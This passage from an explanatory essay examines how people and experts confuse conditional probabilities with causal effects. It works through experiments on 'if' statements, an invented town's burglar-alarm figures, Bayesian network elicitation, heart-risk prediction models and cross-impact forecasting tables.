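For both drugs, three-quarters of the patients with a rash had taken the drug. But 3 rashes against 1 could easily be chance, so the doctor should give considerable weight to the possibility that drug X is harmless. For drug Y, a link is almost certain. The new patient's rash is also slight evidence of a link, which raises the answer for drug X to 59%. Even if there is a link, the answer is 70% rather than 75%, because 20 patients are too few to establish the rates exactly.

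The doctor would be right to give a higher answer for drug Y, but an experimenter who took 75% as the correct answer for both drugs would conclude that the doctor was letting causal strength distort a diagnostic judgement. In two studies, Meder, Mayrhofer and Waldmann found that people's diagnostic judgements did depend on how likely and how strong the causal link appeared to be, as well as on the observed P(cause|effect). The model matched participants' answers better than rival theories of diagnosis did.

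This account applies the laws of probability to a different problem, in which the causal structure is unknown and the cases are only a sample. It therefore doesn't justify causal answers when there is nothing to estimate. If the doctor had records on 2,000 patients, with rashes in 300 of the 1,000 who took drug X and 100 of the 1,000 who did not, the weight of "no link" would fall almost to zero and the averaged answer would be very close to 75%. The cab problem states the percentages, and the eye-colour problem has the same answer in both directions however strong inheritance is, as long as blue eyes are equally common in both generations.

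The experiments by Bes and colleagues on sleep, magnesium and muscle tone are also hard to explain on this account. Doubts about each causal link could explain why people gave lower probabilities when a third variable came between two others, because there were then two links to doubt. But people still gave higher probabilities for predictive chains than for diagnostic chains with the same number of links. The causal story should also have influenced people less as they saw more cases, but the pattern was the same after 60 cases as after 5.

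### Why uncertainty cannot excuse contradictions

The usual answers to the alarm problem fit no probability distribution, so uncertainty about causes cannot justify them. In the two columns of the earlier table, either 18 or 1 of the 54 victims without an alarm buy one after a burglary. Someone who finds both columns equally probable can pool them into 2,000 homes, of which 219 have an alarm, 112 have had a burglary, and 23 are in both groups.

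The probability of a burglary is then 11% given an alarm and 5% given no alarm. The probability of an alarm is 21% given a burglary and 10% given no burglary. Both comparisons go in the same direction, as the symmetry rule requires.

The same is true for any number of causal accounts and any weights, because a weighted average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution. Someone could still reach contradictory answers by averaging the conditional probabilities with fixed weights, ignoring what the new fact indicates about which account is right. But that would be an error in the averaging, and it would be a coincidence if it always favoured the causal answer.

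The contradiction disappears if the answers are about interventions. This is the main appeal of the idea that people are answering a different question.

### What people mean by "if"

Experimenters often use the word "if" to ask for a conditional probability, so it matters how people understand that word. Philosophers commonly describe how people judge "if" statements with the Ramsey test, named after Frank Ramsey. To judge "if A, then B", a person adds A to their beliefs, changes as little else as possible, and then considers how probable B is.

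The test does not specify how to add A. In the barometer example, someone who imagines learning that the needle has fallen will answer 68%, while someone who imagines pushing it down will answer 19%.

Many experiments have found that people's ratings of the probability of "if A, then B" are close to their estimates of P(B|A). In 2007, for example, David Over and colleagues asked people about conditionals such as one linking rising car ownership to worse traffic. The ratings showed little sign that people were considering what would happen to traffic if car ownership did not rise. They seemed to consider this only when they judged how strongly one thing causes the other.

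*Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance* (Sikorski, van Dongen and Sprenger, 2024) compares causal claims with "if" statements. Most people accept that smoking causes lung cancer, but not that if someone smokes, they will get lung cancer. A causal claim can be true even when the effect remains unlikely, whereas an "if" statement seems to require that the effect be likely.

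In the first experiment, 56 people read 19 short scenarios, including one about whether banning alcohol would reduce crime. For each scenario, participants estimated the probability of the outcome with and without assuming that the cause would occur, and judged whether the causal claim and the matching "if" statement were true. When they accepted the causal claim, they accepted the "if" statement 83% of the time. When they accepted the "if" statement, they rejected the causal claim only 4.7% of the time.

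Sikorski and colleagues deliberately chose statements with a natural causal interpretation, so the second figure is weak evidence that "if" implies a cause. They left out examples such as "if I have a fever now, my muscles will ache tomorrow", where an infection would cause both. They acknowledge that including such statements would have changed the result.

People's estimates of the conditional probability explained 48% of the variation in whether they judged the "if" statements true. Adding a measure of how far the cause raised the probability of the effect explained at most one percentage point more. This is evidence that people do not judge "if" statements by causal strength alone. It is weaker evidence that they read them evidentially, because a ban on alcohol is an intervention, and learning that a government has banned alcohol will usually lead to similar predictions about crime as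 imagining that it does so.

Sikorski and colleagues noticed that people might read their question about the crime rate "if" alcohol is banned as asking for the probability of the whole "if" statement. In a second experiment, they asked people to suppose that alcohol was banned and then judge how likely crime was to fall. The conditional probability still predicted judgements of the "if" statements, and people who accepted an "if" statement rejected the causal claim in 9% to 11% of cases. The sample and the details of the scenarios also changed, so the difference from the first experiment may not be due to the new wording.

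### When A makes no difference to B

Conditional probability and causal strength are easier to tell apart when A is irrelevant to B. If Paul is wearing a shirt, his car will very probably work normally, because it would probably do so anyway. The conditional probability is high even though the shirt has no causal effect on the car.

According to van Rooij and Schulz (2022), in *Causal relevance of conditionals*, the first part of an "if" statement is causally relevant to the second under standard background conditions. In earlier work, they had proposed measuring how acceptable an "if" statement is by its causal power, which is the strength w in the noisy-OR rule. Causal power can be calculated from two conditional probabilities:

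w = (P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (1 − P(e|not c))

In the cellar example, this gives (0.72 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.60. If people forget about other causes, they will treat P(e|not c) as zero, and P(e|c) will seem equal to w. Van Rooij and Schulz suggested that this could be why "if" ratings so often match the conditional probability.

Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues tested the proposal with 681 people and 12 scenarios. Conditional probability predicted the "if" ratings better than causal power did, and the best predictor combined conditional probability with whether A was relevant to B. When A raised the probability of B, the "if" ratings were nearly identical to people's estimates of P(B|A), but the ratings were lower when A was irrelevant. Mentioning another possible cause, such as Paul driving downhill in a scenario about his car speeding up, made no detectable difference.

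In another experiment, 221 people watched an animated machine in which a falling bowling ball made mice run in a wheel, which usually led to a basketball dropping into a basket. The mice sometimes slept through the impact or started running without it. When people estimated the conditional probability at 75%, their average rating of the "if" statement depended on what it was about:

| "If" statement about the basketball dropping | Average rating |
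|---|---|
| If the bowling ball falls (makes a drop more likely) | 74% |
| If the bricks look brighter (irrelevant) | 50% |
| If no bowling ball moves (makes a drop less likely) | 37% |

The wording of the question therefore affects the answer. People asked to suppose A and then judge B can give a high probability even when A is irrelevant, but people asked to rate the statement "if A, then B" seem to rate it lower when A gives no reason to expect B. An expert who rates such a statement at 50% may still believe that the conditional probability is 75%.

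These results count against a purely causal reading of "suppose A", because the causal strength of an irrelevant fact is zero. They are less informative when A is a cause. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues calculated causal power from each person's own conditional probabilities. If someone had answered "suppose A" with the causal strength, the formula would have subtracted the contribution of other causes a second time and given too low a figure. The experiment therefore does not show whether the people in Fernbach's studies reported a conditional probability or a causal strength.

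### Observing and intervening

Waldmann and Hagmayer found that people who have only watched a causal system still make different predictions depending on whether someone observed an event or produced it. Participants' predictions also reflected the arrangement and strength of the causes, so people seem able to estimate the effect of an intervention they have never seen.

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, studied inferences like the one about the light and its switch. They call it "undoing" when someone concludes that unscrewing the bulb would not change the switch's position, because the imagined intervention breaks the link between an event and its usual causes.

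They ran four studies of undoing and reported six in a longer paper in 2005. When the problems said that one event caused another, people mostly reasoned as undoing requires. In the studies that directly compared observing an effect with intervening to produce or prevent it, people treated the effect as evidence about its cause only when it was observed. The results were less consistent when the problems used "if A, then B" in place of "A causes B". The word "if" alone evidently does not make everyone think of the same causal model.

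Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues looked for the same distinction in judgements of "if" statements. They showed 542 people a version of the machine in which one bowling ball set off two separate sequences, one ending with a yellow basketball falling and the other with a red one falling. Some people judged an inference from the bowling ball to the yellow basketball, others the reverse, and others an inference from the yellow basketball to the red one. Everyone rated an ordinary "if" statement and a counterfactual one about what would have happened if someone had prevented the first event in the inference, for instance by gluing a basketball in place. They also judged whether the first event had caused the second.

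| Inference from A to B | If A, then B | If A had not happened, B would not have | A caused B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | 67% | 64% | 70% |
| One effect to the other | 58% | 47% | 50% |
| Effect to cause | 56% | 24% | 13% |

When people reasoned from effect to cause, they judged the "if" statement 32 points more probable than the counterfactual. If they had read both statements evidentially, the gap would have been only about 7 points on average, whether they reasoned from effect to cause or from cause to effect. So people were treating the imagined prevention as an intervention, but they did not read the ordinary "if" statement that way.

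The figures for the two basketballs are harder to interpret. Many people thought the yellow basketball had caused the red one to fall, perhaps because a cover hid the machinery after the first run. A smaller experiment with 166 people found a gap when the statement went from the later basketball to the earlier one, but no clear gap in the other direction. People may find it easier to recognise that one event did not cause another when the order of events rules it out.

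The first column also gives some support to Tversky and Kahneman. In the runs that people watched, the conditional probabilities averaged 73% for all three inferences, but people gave the highest "if" ratings to the inference from cause to effect. Bes and colleagues found a similar pattern. People can therefore read a statement evidentially and still give a higher probability when the evidence is a cause.

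Günther's philosophical account in *Causal and Evidential Conditionals* (2022) fits this mixture of results. It treats a person's beliefs as including a causal model, which the person can use to reason about both what A would bring about and what A indicates. On this view, someone can use a causal model without reading "if" causally. For example, a doctor can use the knowledge that pneumonia causes fever to infer pneumonia from a fever.

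### Which account fits which finding?

The experiments on observing and intervening show that people can answer both questions when the difference is clear, but not which question they answer when the wording is "given A". Testing that would require comparing answers to the "given A" wording with answers to the two versions that make the difference clear.

The alarm problem would suit such a test. One group could answer the original question. A second group could suppose they learn at the end of the year that Peter has an alarm, and judge the probability that burglars broke in during the year. A third could judge the same probability, supposing instead that a relative pays for Peter to have an alarm installed on 1 January.

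If the wording is responsible, answers to the original question should match the third group's, and the second group's answers should fit the belief that victims buy alarms. If people are biased, the second group should still give too much weight to deterrence. The version about learning at the end of the year also makes clear that the burglary could have come first, so a fair test would need to make that clear in the original question too.

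Existing evidence suggests that wording is not the whole explanation. Bes and colleagues asked about a woman who already slept well, not about making someone sleep better, and still found a small preference for predictive chains. The mental-health practitioners judged a patient who already had depression, yet their predictions ignored other causes of lethargy. Wording could explain these results only if people hear a causal question even when the words describe an observed fact. The bias account is simpler, but the reversals in the alarm and mercury problems are much larger, and a different reading of the question remains a plausible cause of those.

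## What goes wrong in a model when an expert answers causally?

Suppose a modeller asks an expert for the probability of a burglary given an alarm, and enters the answer in the table of a Bayesian network. If the expert has instead given the probability of a burglary after someone fits an alarm, the network's outputs will be wrong, but nothing in the network will reveal the mistake. A network's tables always define a coherent probability distribution, so its outputs cannot contradict each other as people's answers to the original alarm problem do.

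### An invented town

The figures for this town are invented. It has 10,000 homes, and 30% of them are in areas with a high risk of burglary. On 1 January, 60% of the homes in high-risk areas and 10% of those in low-risk areas have an alarm, and nobody fits or removes one during the year. In high-risk areas, burglars break into 10% of the homes with an alarm and 20% of the homes without one. In low-risk areas, they break into 1% of the homes with an alarm and 2% of those without. Homes in the same type of area are otherwise alike, so an alarm halves the risk in both types of area.

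| | Homes with an alarm | Burglaries in them | Homes without an alarm | Burglaries in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk areas | 1,800 | 180 | 1,200 | 240 |
| Low-risk areas | 700 | 7 | 6,300 | 126 |
| Whole town | 2,500 | 187 | 7,500 | 366 |

The bottom row gives the conditional probabilities:

P(burglary|alarm) = 187 / 2,500 = 7.5%

P(burglary|no alarm) = 366 / 7,500 = 4.9%

Burglars break into homes with alarms more often than homes without them, even though every alarm deters burglars. This is because 72% of the homes with an alarm are in high-risk areas, compared with 16% of the homes without one. The area's risk is a common cause of alarms and burglaries.

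To find the intervention probabilities, imagine that the council fits an alarm in every home, or removes every alarm. The share of homes in high-risk areas stays at 30% either way:

P(burglary|do(alarm)) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7%

P(burglary|do(no alarm)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 7.4%

Learning that a home has an alarm should make us expect more burglaries there, but installing one makes a burglary less likely. An expert who answers causally therefore reverses the ranking, giving homes with alarms a lower probability of burglary than homes without them.

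### The insurer and the householder

Suppose the modeller leaves out the areas and draws a network with a single arrow from alarm to burglary. Its tables hold the share of homes with an alarm, which is 25%, and the probability of a burglary with and without one. An expert who reads "given an alarm" causally supplies 3.7% for homes with an alarm and 7.4% for homes without.

An insurer uses this network to set a premium for a home, knowing only whether it has an alarm. Before the insurer learns whether there is an alarm, the network gives a burglary risk of 0.25 × 3.7% + 0.75 × 7.4% = 6.5%, but the true figure is 5.5%. When the insurer learns that the home has an alarm, it lowers its estimate from 6.5% to 3.7%. With the correct probabilities, it would have raised its estimate from 5.5% to 7.5%.

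If the average claim is £3,000, the insurer will charge £111 to cover a home with an alarm, although that home costs it £224 a year in claims. It will charge £222 for a home without an alarm, which costs it £146 a year. A competitor who set prices from claims records could attract the customers without alarms, leaving the first insurer with the customers it undercharges.

The same error affects reasoning from burglaries back to alarms. The network gives a 14% probability that a burgled home has an alarm, but 34% of burgled homes in the town have one.

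The causal numbers suit a householder who is about to move to the town, knows nothing about its areas and is deciding whether to fit an alarm. An alarm cuts the risk of burglary from 7.4% to 3.7%, which is worth £111 a year if a burglary costs £3,000. Someone who knows the area can make a better decision, because an alarm saves an average of £300 a year in a high-risk area and only £30 in a low-risk one.

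### The opposite mistake

A modeller who fills the table from claims records will enter 7.5% for homes with an alarm and 4.9% for homes without. The insurer can set accurate premiums from these figures, but a householder who reads them causally will conclude that fitting an alarm raises the risk by half. If the police used the network to give free alarms to the homes with the highest predicted risk, they would start with homes that already had one.

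Doctors face this problem with models that predict heart disease. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, built several such models from the records of 4 million British patients. Their example is Jane, an imaginary 65-year-old woman with diabetes and raised blood pressure. An ordinary predictive model puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 17.7% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 15.3% if she does not. When they fixed the effect of the drugs at a value from earlier research on treatment, her risk became 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without them.

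*Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* reports and explains the same pattern in another set of formulas. Of two people with the same blood pressure, the one on medication has probably had longer-lasting or more severe high blood pressure. The formulas therefore cannot show how one patient's risk would change on starting treatment.

Replacing all such figures with causal ones would make the predictions worse, because being on medication is a useful sign of underlying illness. When Sperrin and colleagues fixed the effects of blood pressure, weight and cholesterol at causal values, the predictions were off by 0.5 percentage points on average. A two-part model reduced this to 0.1 points. The first part is an ordinary predictive model, which uses a patient's current medication as evidence. The second part applies the causal effect of any change the patient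 makes. The model puts Jane's risk at 16.9% as she is, and at 10.7% if drugs lower her systolic blood pressure from 140 to 120.

The same method works for a resident of the invented town who has no alarm. Not having one suggests that the home is in a low-risk area, so the current risk is 4.9%. Fitting an alarm would halve it to 2.4%.

Predicting the outcome of a case nobody will change requires the conditional probability, while making a decision requires the probability of the outcome under each available action, given what the decision-maker already knows about the case. Each action must be specified precisely, because a visible alarm box may deter burglars better than a silent alarm. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* accordingly defines cause so that every causal claim is relative to a set of decisions.

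Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that developers mostly judge automated decision systems by their predictive accuracy, while the institutions that use them want better outcomes. In one of their examples, a Wisconsin system identifies pupils at risk of dropping out of school, but an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' success. Even a perfect prediction of who will drop out does not show which pupils extra help would keep in school. That may explain the result, although poor support for the pupils the system identified could too.

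### When both readings call for the same number

The remedy is to add the missing common cause to the diagram. In the town, this means drawing arrows from area risk to both alarm and burglary, and keeping the arrow from alarm to burglary. The burglary table then has four entries: 10% and 20% for high-risk areas, and 1% and 2% for low-risk areas.

For the entry on a home with an alarm in a high-risk area, an expert who reads the question evidentially thinks of the 1,800 such homes, 180 of which have a burglary, while one who reads it causally imagines fitting an alarm in a high-risk home. Both should answer 10%, because homes in the same type of area differ only in whether they have an alarm.

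This agreement holds for every table in a network whose arrows run from cause to effect and which includes every common cause of any two of its variables. *Bayesian Causal Inference with Gaussian Process Networks* (2024) calls the second requirement causal sufficiency. In such a network, the probability of a variable given all its parents is the same whether someone observes the parents' values or sets them. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, call this equality "parents do/see" and prove that it follows from the standard definition of a causal network.

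The proof starts from the way a network combines its tables. Write v₁, …, vₙ for the values of the variables and paᵢ for the values of the parents of variable i. The probability of any combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁|pa₁) × … × P(vₙ|paₙ)

An intervention replaces whatever normally determines a variable and leaves the other causal processes alone. The probabilities after an intervention are therefore the same product without the tables for the variables it sets. This step relies on the two requirements.

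Now take a variable Y and set all its parents to the values pa. Call the remaining variables W₁ to Wₖ, numbered so that any arrow between two of them runs from a lower number to a higher one. With the parents' tables gone,

P(y, w₁, …, wₖ|do(pa)) = P(y|pa) × P(w₁|pa₁) × … × P(wₖ|paₖ)

where pa₁ to paₖ now stand for the values of the parents of W₁ to Wₖ. To find the probability of y alone, add up the right-hand side over all the values of the W variables, starting with Wₖ. No other table in the product depends on Wₖ, because Wₖ is not a parent of Y and has no arrow to a lower-numbered W. Its own probabilities add up to 1, so it drops out. The same argument then removes Wₖ₋₁ and all the others, which leaves

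P(y|do(pa)) = P(y|pa)

The town's network shows what happens when someone sets only one of the parents. Write r for area risk, a for alarm and b for burglary. The full product is P(r) × P(a|r) × P(b|a,r). Setting both area and alarm removes the first two tables and leaves P(b|a,r), as the proof requires. Setting the alarm alone removes only the middle table, so adding up over the two types of area gives

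P(b|do(a)) = Σ P(b|a,r) × P(r)

Pearl (2019), in *Section in Stuart Russell’s Chapter 13 Probabilistic Reasoning*, calls this the adjustment formula. The ordinary conditional probability uses the same burglary table with different weights:

P(b|a) = Σ P(b|a,r) × P(r|a)

| | Probability that the area is high-risk | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a home has an alarm | 72% | 7.5% |
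| Learn that a home has no alarm | 16% | 4.9% |
| Fit an alarm | 30% | 3.7% |
| Prevent anyone from fitting an alarm | 30% | 7.4% |

One network can therefore serve both the insurer and the householder. The expert supplies four numbers that do not depend on how the expert reads "given", and the software calculates the probability each user needs.

The direction of the arrows matters even when there is no common cause. In an example of Pearl's, a network with an arrow from smoke to fire can represent the same probabilities as one with an arrow from fire to smoke. But the first network requires the probability of fire given smoke. That probability is high if smoke is read as evidence of fire. If smoke is read as a cause, it is only the base rate of fires, because making smoke does not start a fire. Pearl recommends asking experts which variable responds to the other, and drawing the arrow towards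 the one that responds.

Adding a common cause means the expert must supply more numbers and hold all the other parents fixed when judging the effect of one of them. If the expert doesn't hold them fixed, the model can count an effect twice. Suppose Jane starts taking the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The model with the fixed drug effect had predicted a risk of 12.8% on treatment, but now puts it at 11.1%, because it counts the fall in blood pressure both as part of the drugs' total effect and as a lower blood-pressure reading. An expert filling in a table that includes both drugs and blood pressure should exclude from the drugs' effect whatever they achieve by lowering blood pressure.

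The remedy also does not correct an expert who forgets other causes, as in the flooded-cellar example, because the expert's answer is too low on both readings.

### When the common cause is unknown

If nobody has thought of area risk, the modeller has only the totals in the bottom row of the town's table. The same totals could come from a town where all areas are alike and alarms attract burglars by signalling that a home contains something valuable. The modeller cannot tell the two towns apart from records of alarms and burglaries alone, however many records there are.

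The records do set some limits. Fitting an alarm in every home would change nothing for the 2,500 homes that already have one, so their 187 burglaries would still occur. The other 7,500 homes could have between 0 and 7,500 burglaries. P(burglary|do(alarm)) must therefore lie between 1.9% and 76.9%. Likewise, P(burglary|do(no alarm)) must lie between 3.7% and 28.7%. The lower limits follow from an inequality that Bareinboim and colleagues give for causal networks, P(b|do(a)) ≥ P(a and b). An expert who expects alarms in every home to cut burglaries to 1% must be wrong, but the ranges overlap so much that we cannot tell from the records whether alarms help.

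By contrast, *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects* (2012) notes that a modeller with the causal diagram and data on every variable in it can calculate every causal effect.

A modeller can sometimes adjust for a common cause that is known but cannot be measured. Suppose area risk influences people's decisions to buy alarms only through letters in which insurers recommend them, and the modeller knows which homes received a letter. The modeller can then compare homes with and without alarms, first among those that received a letter and then among those that did not, and average the two results, weighted by group size. Pearl's back-door criterion is the general rule for finding variables that can be used in place of the unmeasured cause. But Pearl warns that many causes in real problems remain hidden and that some have no name.

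The difficulty remains even with large datasets. Sperrin and colleagues also tried to estimate the effects of treatment from their patients' records, using the factors doctors had recorded. The estimates came out reversed, which suggests that unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients still distorted the comparison.

### Asking experts for missing common causes

Methods for drawing a diagram from an expert's knowledge are meant to expose these gaps before anyone asks for a probability. In *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks*, Nadkarni and Shenoy (2004) began with an open interview, asking a student who was thinking of buying a used Honda what factors mattered and following up on each one. They then drew a map of causes and effects from the transcript.

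An arrow missing from such a map may mean only that the expert did not mention the link, but in a Bayesian network it means that neither variable directly influences the other. Nadkarni and Shenoy therefore return to the expert with a list of pairs, or with a grid in which the expert marks each possible effect as positive, negative or absent. The student's review of the map added three links, including one from the car's mileage to its performance. But the grid contains only factors already mentioned, so it is better at finding missing arrows than missing variables.

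The review can also correct arrows that point the wrong way. A buyer who says that a dent means the car has been in an accident is reasoning from effect to cause, and a careless modeller might draw an arrow from dent to accident. If an expert describes a loop, Nadkarni and Shenoy split one variable into two periods. For the original alarm problem, this would give an arrow from having an alarm in January to a burglary, and another from a burglary to having an alarm in December. No table would then contain the probability of a burglary given having an alarm in December, and the software would calculate it from the probabilities in the tables.

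Guo and Zhao (2023), in *Confounder selection via iterative graph expansion*, search for missing variables directly. Their procedure starts with just two variables, such as alarm and burglary, and asks the expert up to three questions:

1. Is there a common cause of the two whose influence the variables already chosen do not fully account for?
2. If so, can we observe it?
3. If not, which observable variables carry all of its influence on one of the two?

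In the town, the answer to the first question is area risk. If the modeller has no data on areas, the answer to the third is the insurers' letters. The procedure then repeats the questions for pairs that include the new variable, and stops when no chain of possible common causes connects alarm to burglary. If no observable variables are sufficient, it marks the link as one that the modeller cannot control for. The expert does not have to draw a full diagram or say how the common causes affect each other.

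Guo and Zhao prove that the procedure finds a sufficient set of variables if one exists and the expert answers every question correctly. An expert who has never thought of area risk will answer "no" to the first question, and the procedure will end too soon.

Prompts may help experts notice common causes. Kyrimi, Neves and colleagues (2020), in *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development*, observe that experts do not think in terms of conditional dependence. They have the modeller sort medical variables into familiar types, such as risk factors, conditions, symptoms and treatments, and connect them with standard patterns. A risk factor that appears under two conditions is then easy to recognise as a common cause. *CausalChat* (2024) describes a tool in which a language model suggests common causes for an existing diagram. Three experts from the developers' university tried it,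 and one said it drew attention to factors experts might overlook. The test was too small to show how many real common causes such a tool would find or how many false ones it would add.

*DoWhy* (2021) warns that experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation, and suggests showing them what-if scenarios and feedback from data. In the town, a modeller could show the expert that the causal estimates of 3.7% and 7.4% conflict with claims records of 7.5% and 4.9%. The conflict would give them both a reason to keep looking, though it would not reveal what was missing, and the expert's estimates might be wrong. If they found nothing, the modeller could still use the records to set premiums and the expert's estimates to advise householders.

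## What happens when experts judge how future events affect one another?

In cross-impact analysis, the subject of the Turoff article that Tversky and Kahneman cited, experts judge how possible future events would change one another's probability. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the method in 1966 and first used it in a game called Future, which an aluminium company gave away as a promotional gift. Each card in the game described a possible event. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how much more or less likely it made the other events. Forecasters later applied the method to nuclear power and Paris air traffic, and the CIA used it to study the future of Rhodesia.

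### From a list of events to a simulation

Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) illustrates the procedure with five events that might affect the chemical industry by 2000. The forecaster first chooses the events, usually between 10 and 40, and the forecast does not account for any influence left off the list.

Experts then estimate an initial probability for each event. Next, for every pair, they answer the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" in both directions. Gordon's example gives these answers:

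| If this event occurs | Initial probability | Plastics | Intervention | Computers | Textiles | Declining returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics grows sixfold | 15% | – | 30% | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Government intervenes more in innovation | 20% | 10% | – | 35% | 7% | 40% |
| Computers do much of chemical research | 25% | 15% | 20% | – | 15% | 5% |
| Chemical industry expands into textiles | 10% | 15% | 25% | 25% | – | 15% |
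| Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 25% | 15% | 50% | 20% | – |

Experts must answer n² − n questions about n events, so 10 events require 90 answers and 40 require 1,560. Gordon remarks that they are likely to tire before the end.

A computer then simulates the future many times. It picks an event at random and uses a random number to decide whether the event occurs. If government intervention occurs, for example, the probability of declining returns rises from 20% to 40%. The program makes this change by multiplying the odds, which go from 0.25 to 0.67, by 2.67. If intervention does not occur, the probability of declining returns has to fall to

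(0.20 − 0.20 × 0.40) / 0.80 = 15%

so that the average over both cases is still 20%. The program continues until it has decided every event, then starts again. The share of runs in which an event occurs is its final probability.

To test a policy, the forecaster changes an initial probability and reruns the simulation. When Gordon made government intervention certain, the probability of declining returns rose to 29%, compared with the expert's answer of 40%. When he made computer research certain, it fell to 13%, compared with the expert's 5%. The random order of events probably explains both gaps, because in about half the runs the program determines whether returns decline before it reaches the event that should influence them. The results are close to the midpoints between the initial probability and the expert's answers, which are 30% and 12.5%.

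The program therefore treats each answer as the effect of an earlier event on a later one. A conditional probability has no such restriction.

### Different numbers under the same name

Forecasters have disagreed about what to ask experts for. In 1968, Gordon and his colleague Hayward wrote the first computer version, which expressed each influence as a coefficient from −10 to +10. A coefficient of +8 describes a strong influence, but it is not a probability, so it cannot by itself violate the laws of probability.

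Norman Dalkey used experts' conditional probabilities to calculate the probabilities of whole scenarios, provided that the experts' answers were coherent (Roponen and Salo, 2023, *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*). A scenario specifies which events happen and which do not, so ten events have 1,024 possible scenarios.

Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, classifies Turoff's version of the method as "assumed consistency". Turoff built a scenario by assuming that every event with a probability of at least 50% would occur and that the rest would not. This gives a single, simple scenario, but it may be very improbable. If ten independent events each have a probability of 60%, the chance that all ten occur is 0.6%.

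The initial probability can also mean two things. In some studies, experts estimate how likely an event is if none of the others has occurred, and the simulation adds the influence of the others. In others, they estimate how likely the event is overall, allowing for everything else that might happen. Gordon calls the second approach more elegant. Only the overall estimate is P(B) in the usual sense, and confusing the two can produce impossible answers.

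### The limits on P(B|A)

Suppose an expert gives A a probability of 80% and B a probability of 30%. Of 100 possible futures, A then occurs in 80 and B in 30. They can occur together in at most 30 futures, so P(B|A) is at most 30/80, or 37.5%. Only 20 futures lack A, so at least 10 of the 30 futures with B must also have A, and P(B|A) is at least 10/80, or 12.5%.

The general rule follows from the same count. P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A) or P(B). It also cannot be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1, because otherwise the futures with A or B would add up to more than 100%. Dividing by P(A) gives

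max(0, (P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A)) ≤ P(B|A) ≤ min(1, P(B) / P(A))

Now suppose the expert believes that A strongly promotes B and gives 70% for P(B|A). B would then occur in 56 of the 80 futures with A, but the expert has already said that it occurs in only 30 futures altogether. The probability of B without A would have to be

(0.30 − 0.80 × 0.70) / 0.20 = −130%

The expert's 30% estimate for B already includes the influence of A, because the expert thought A very likely when making it. Learning that A will certainly happen therefore raises the probability of B only a little, however strong A's influence. The probability can increase by a factor of at most 1/P(A), which is 1.25.

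The expert may have meant 30% as the probability of B without A, and 70% as its probability with A. In that case, P(B) is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 62%, and the figures are consistent. Gordon advises returning inconsistent judgements to the participants, since only they can decide which to change. He considers what they learn from this one of the main benefits of the method.

A version of cross-impact analysis called SMIC, introduced in 1974, makes the mistake easier to find by also asking for the probability of B if A does not occur. The expert's three answers then have to satisfy

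P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

### Contradictions that stay within the limits

All 20 conditional probabilities in Gordon's chemical example are within the limits, but most of them contradict each other. The events are so improbable that the limits exclude very little. The lower limit is zero for every pair, and no upper limit is below 40%.

Gordon reasons that more plastics would increase demand for consumer protection and pollution control, raising the probability of government intervention from 20% to 30%. By Bayes' rule, intervention must then raise the probability of more plastics from 15% to 22.5%. In the table, however, that probability falls to 10%, presumably because governments would restrict plastics. As in the alarm and mercury problems, a harm prompts a remedy that reduces the harm.

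The five events form ten pairs. In two of these, neither event changes the probability of the other. In six, one event raises the probability of the second while the second lowers the probability of the first. In the other two, only one event affects the probability of the other. These last eight pairs all break the symmetry rule for evidence. Gordon made up the figures to teach the method, so they don't measure how often experts contradict themselves. They show how natural it is, even for the method's inventor, to fill a table of conditional probabilities with causal effects.

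The simulation's output does not show these contradictions. Suppose plastics and intervention are the only two events. Both occur in 4.5% of runs when the program simulates plastics first and in 2% when it simulates intervention first, for an average of 3.25%. Across all runs, the probability of intervention given plastics is therefore 21.7%, and the probability of plastics given intervention is 16.3%. These two figures are coherent, since each event makes the other slightly more likely, but neither is close to the expert's estimate.

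The index of *Judgment under Uncertainty* lists "Turoff's problems" on three pages of Tversky and Kahneman's chapter on causal schemas. These are probably the alarm and mercury problems. If so, Tversky and Kahneman's clearest examples of causal answers came from the literature on cross-impact analysis.

### Whether a table of joint probabilities helps

Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that people's answers in several controlled settings often violated the conditions for coherence. Consistency depended on whether people were reasoning from cause to effect or from effect to cause, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely. A causal reading could explain this, but so could the greater difficulty of reasoning from effect to cause.

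People gave significantly fewer inconsistent answers when they had a joint probability table, which shows how often each combination of the two events occurs. This is the table for the expert who answered 70%:

| | B occurs | B does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| A does not occur | −26 | 46 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The expert supplies the totals and one of the four combinations, and subtraction gives the other three. If one of these is a negative number of futures, the expert has clearly made a mistake, but the table does not show which answer is wrong. The expert might lower the 70% to 37% to make everything fit, when the real problem was that the 30% did not allow for A. The table also does not reveal a causal answer that happens to fit the totals.

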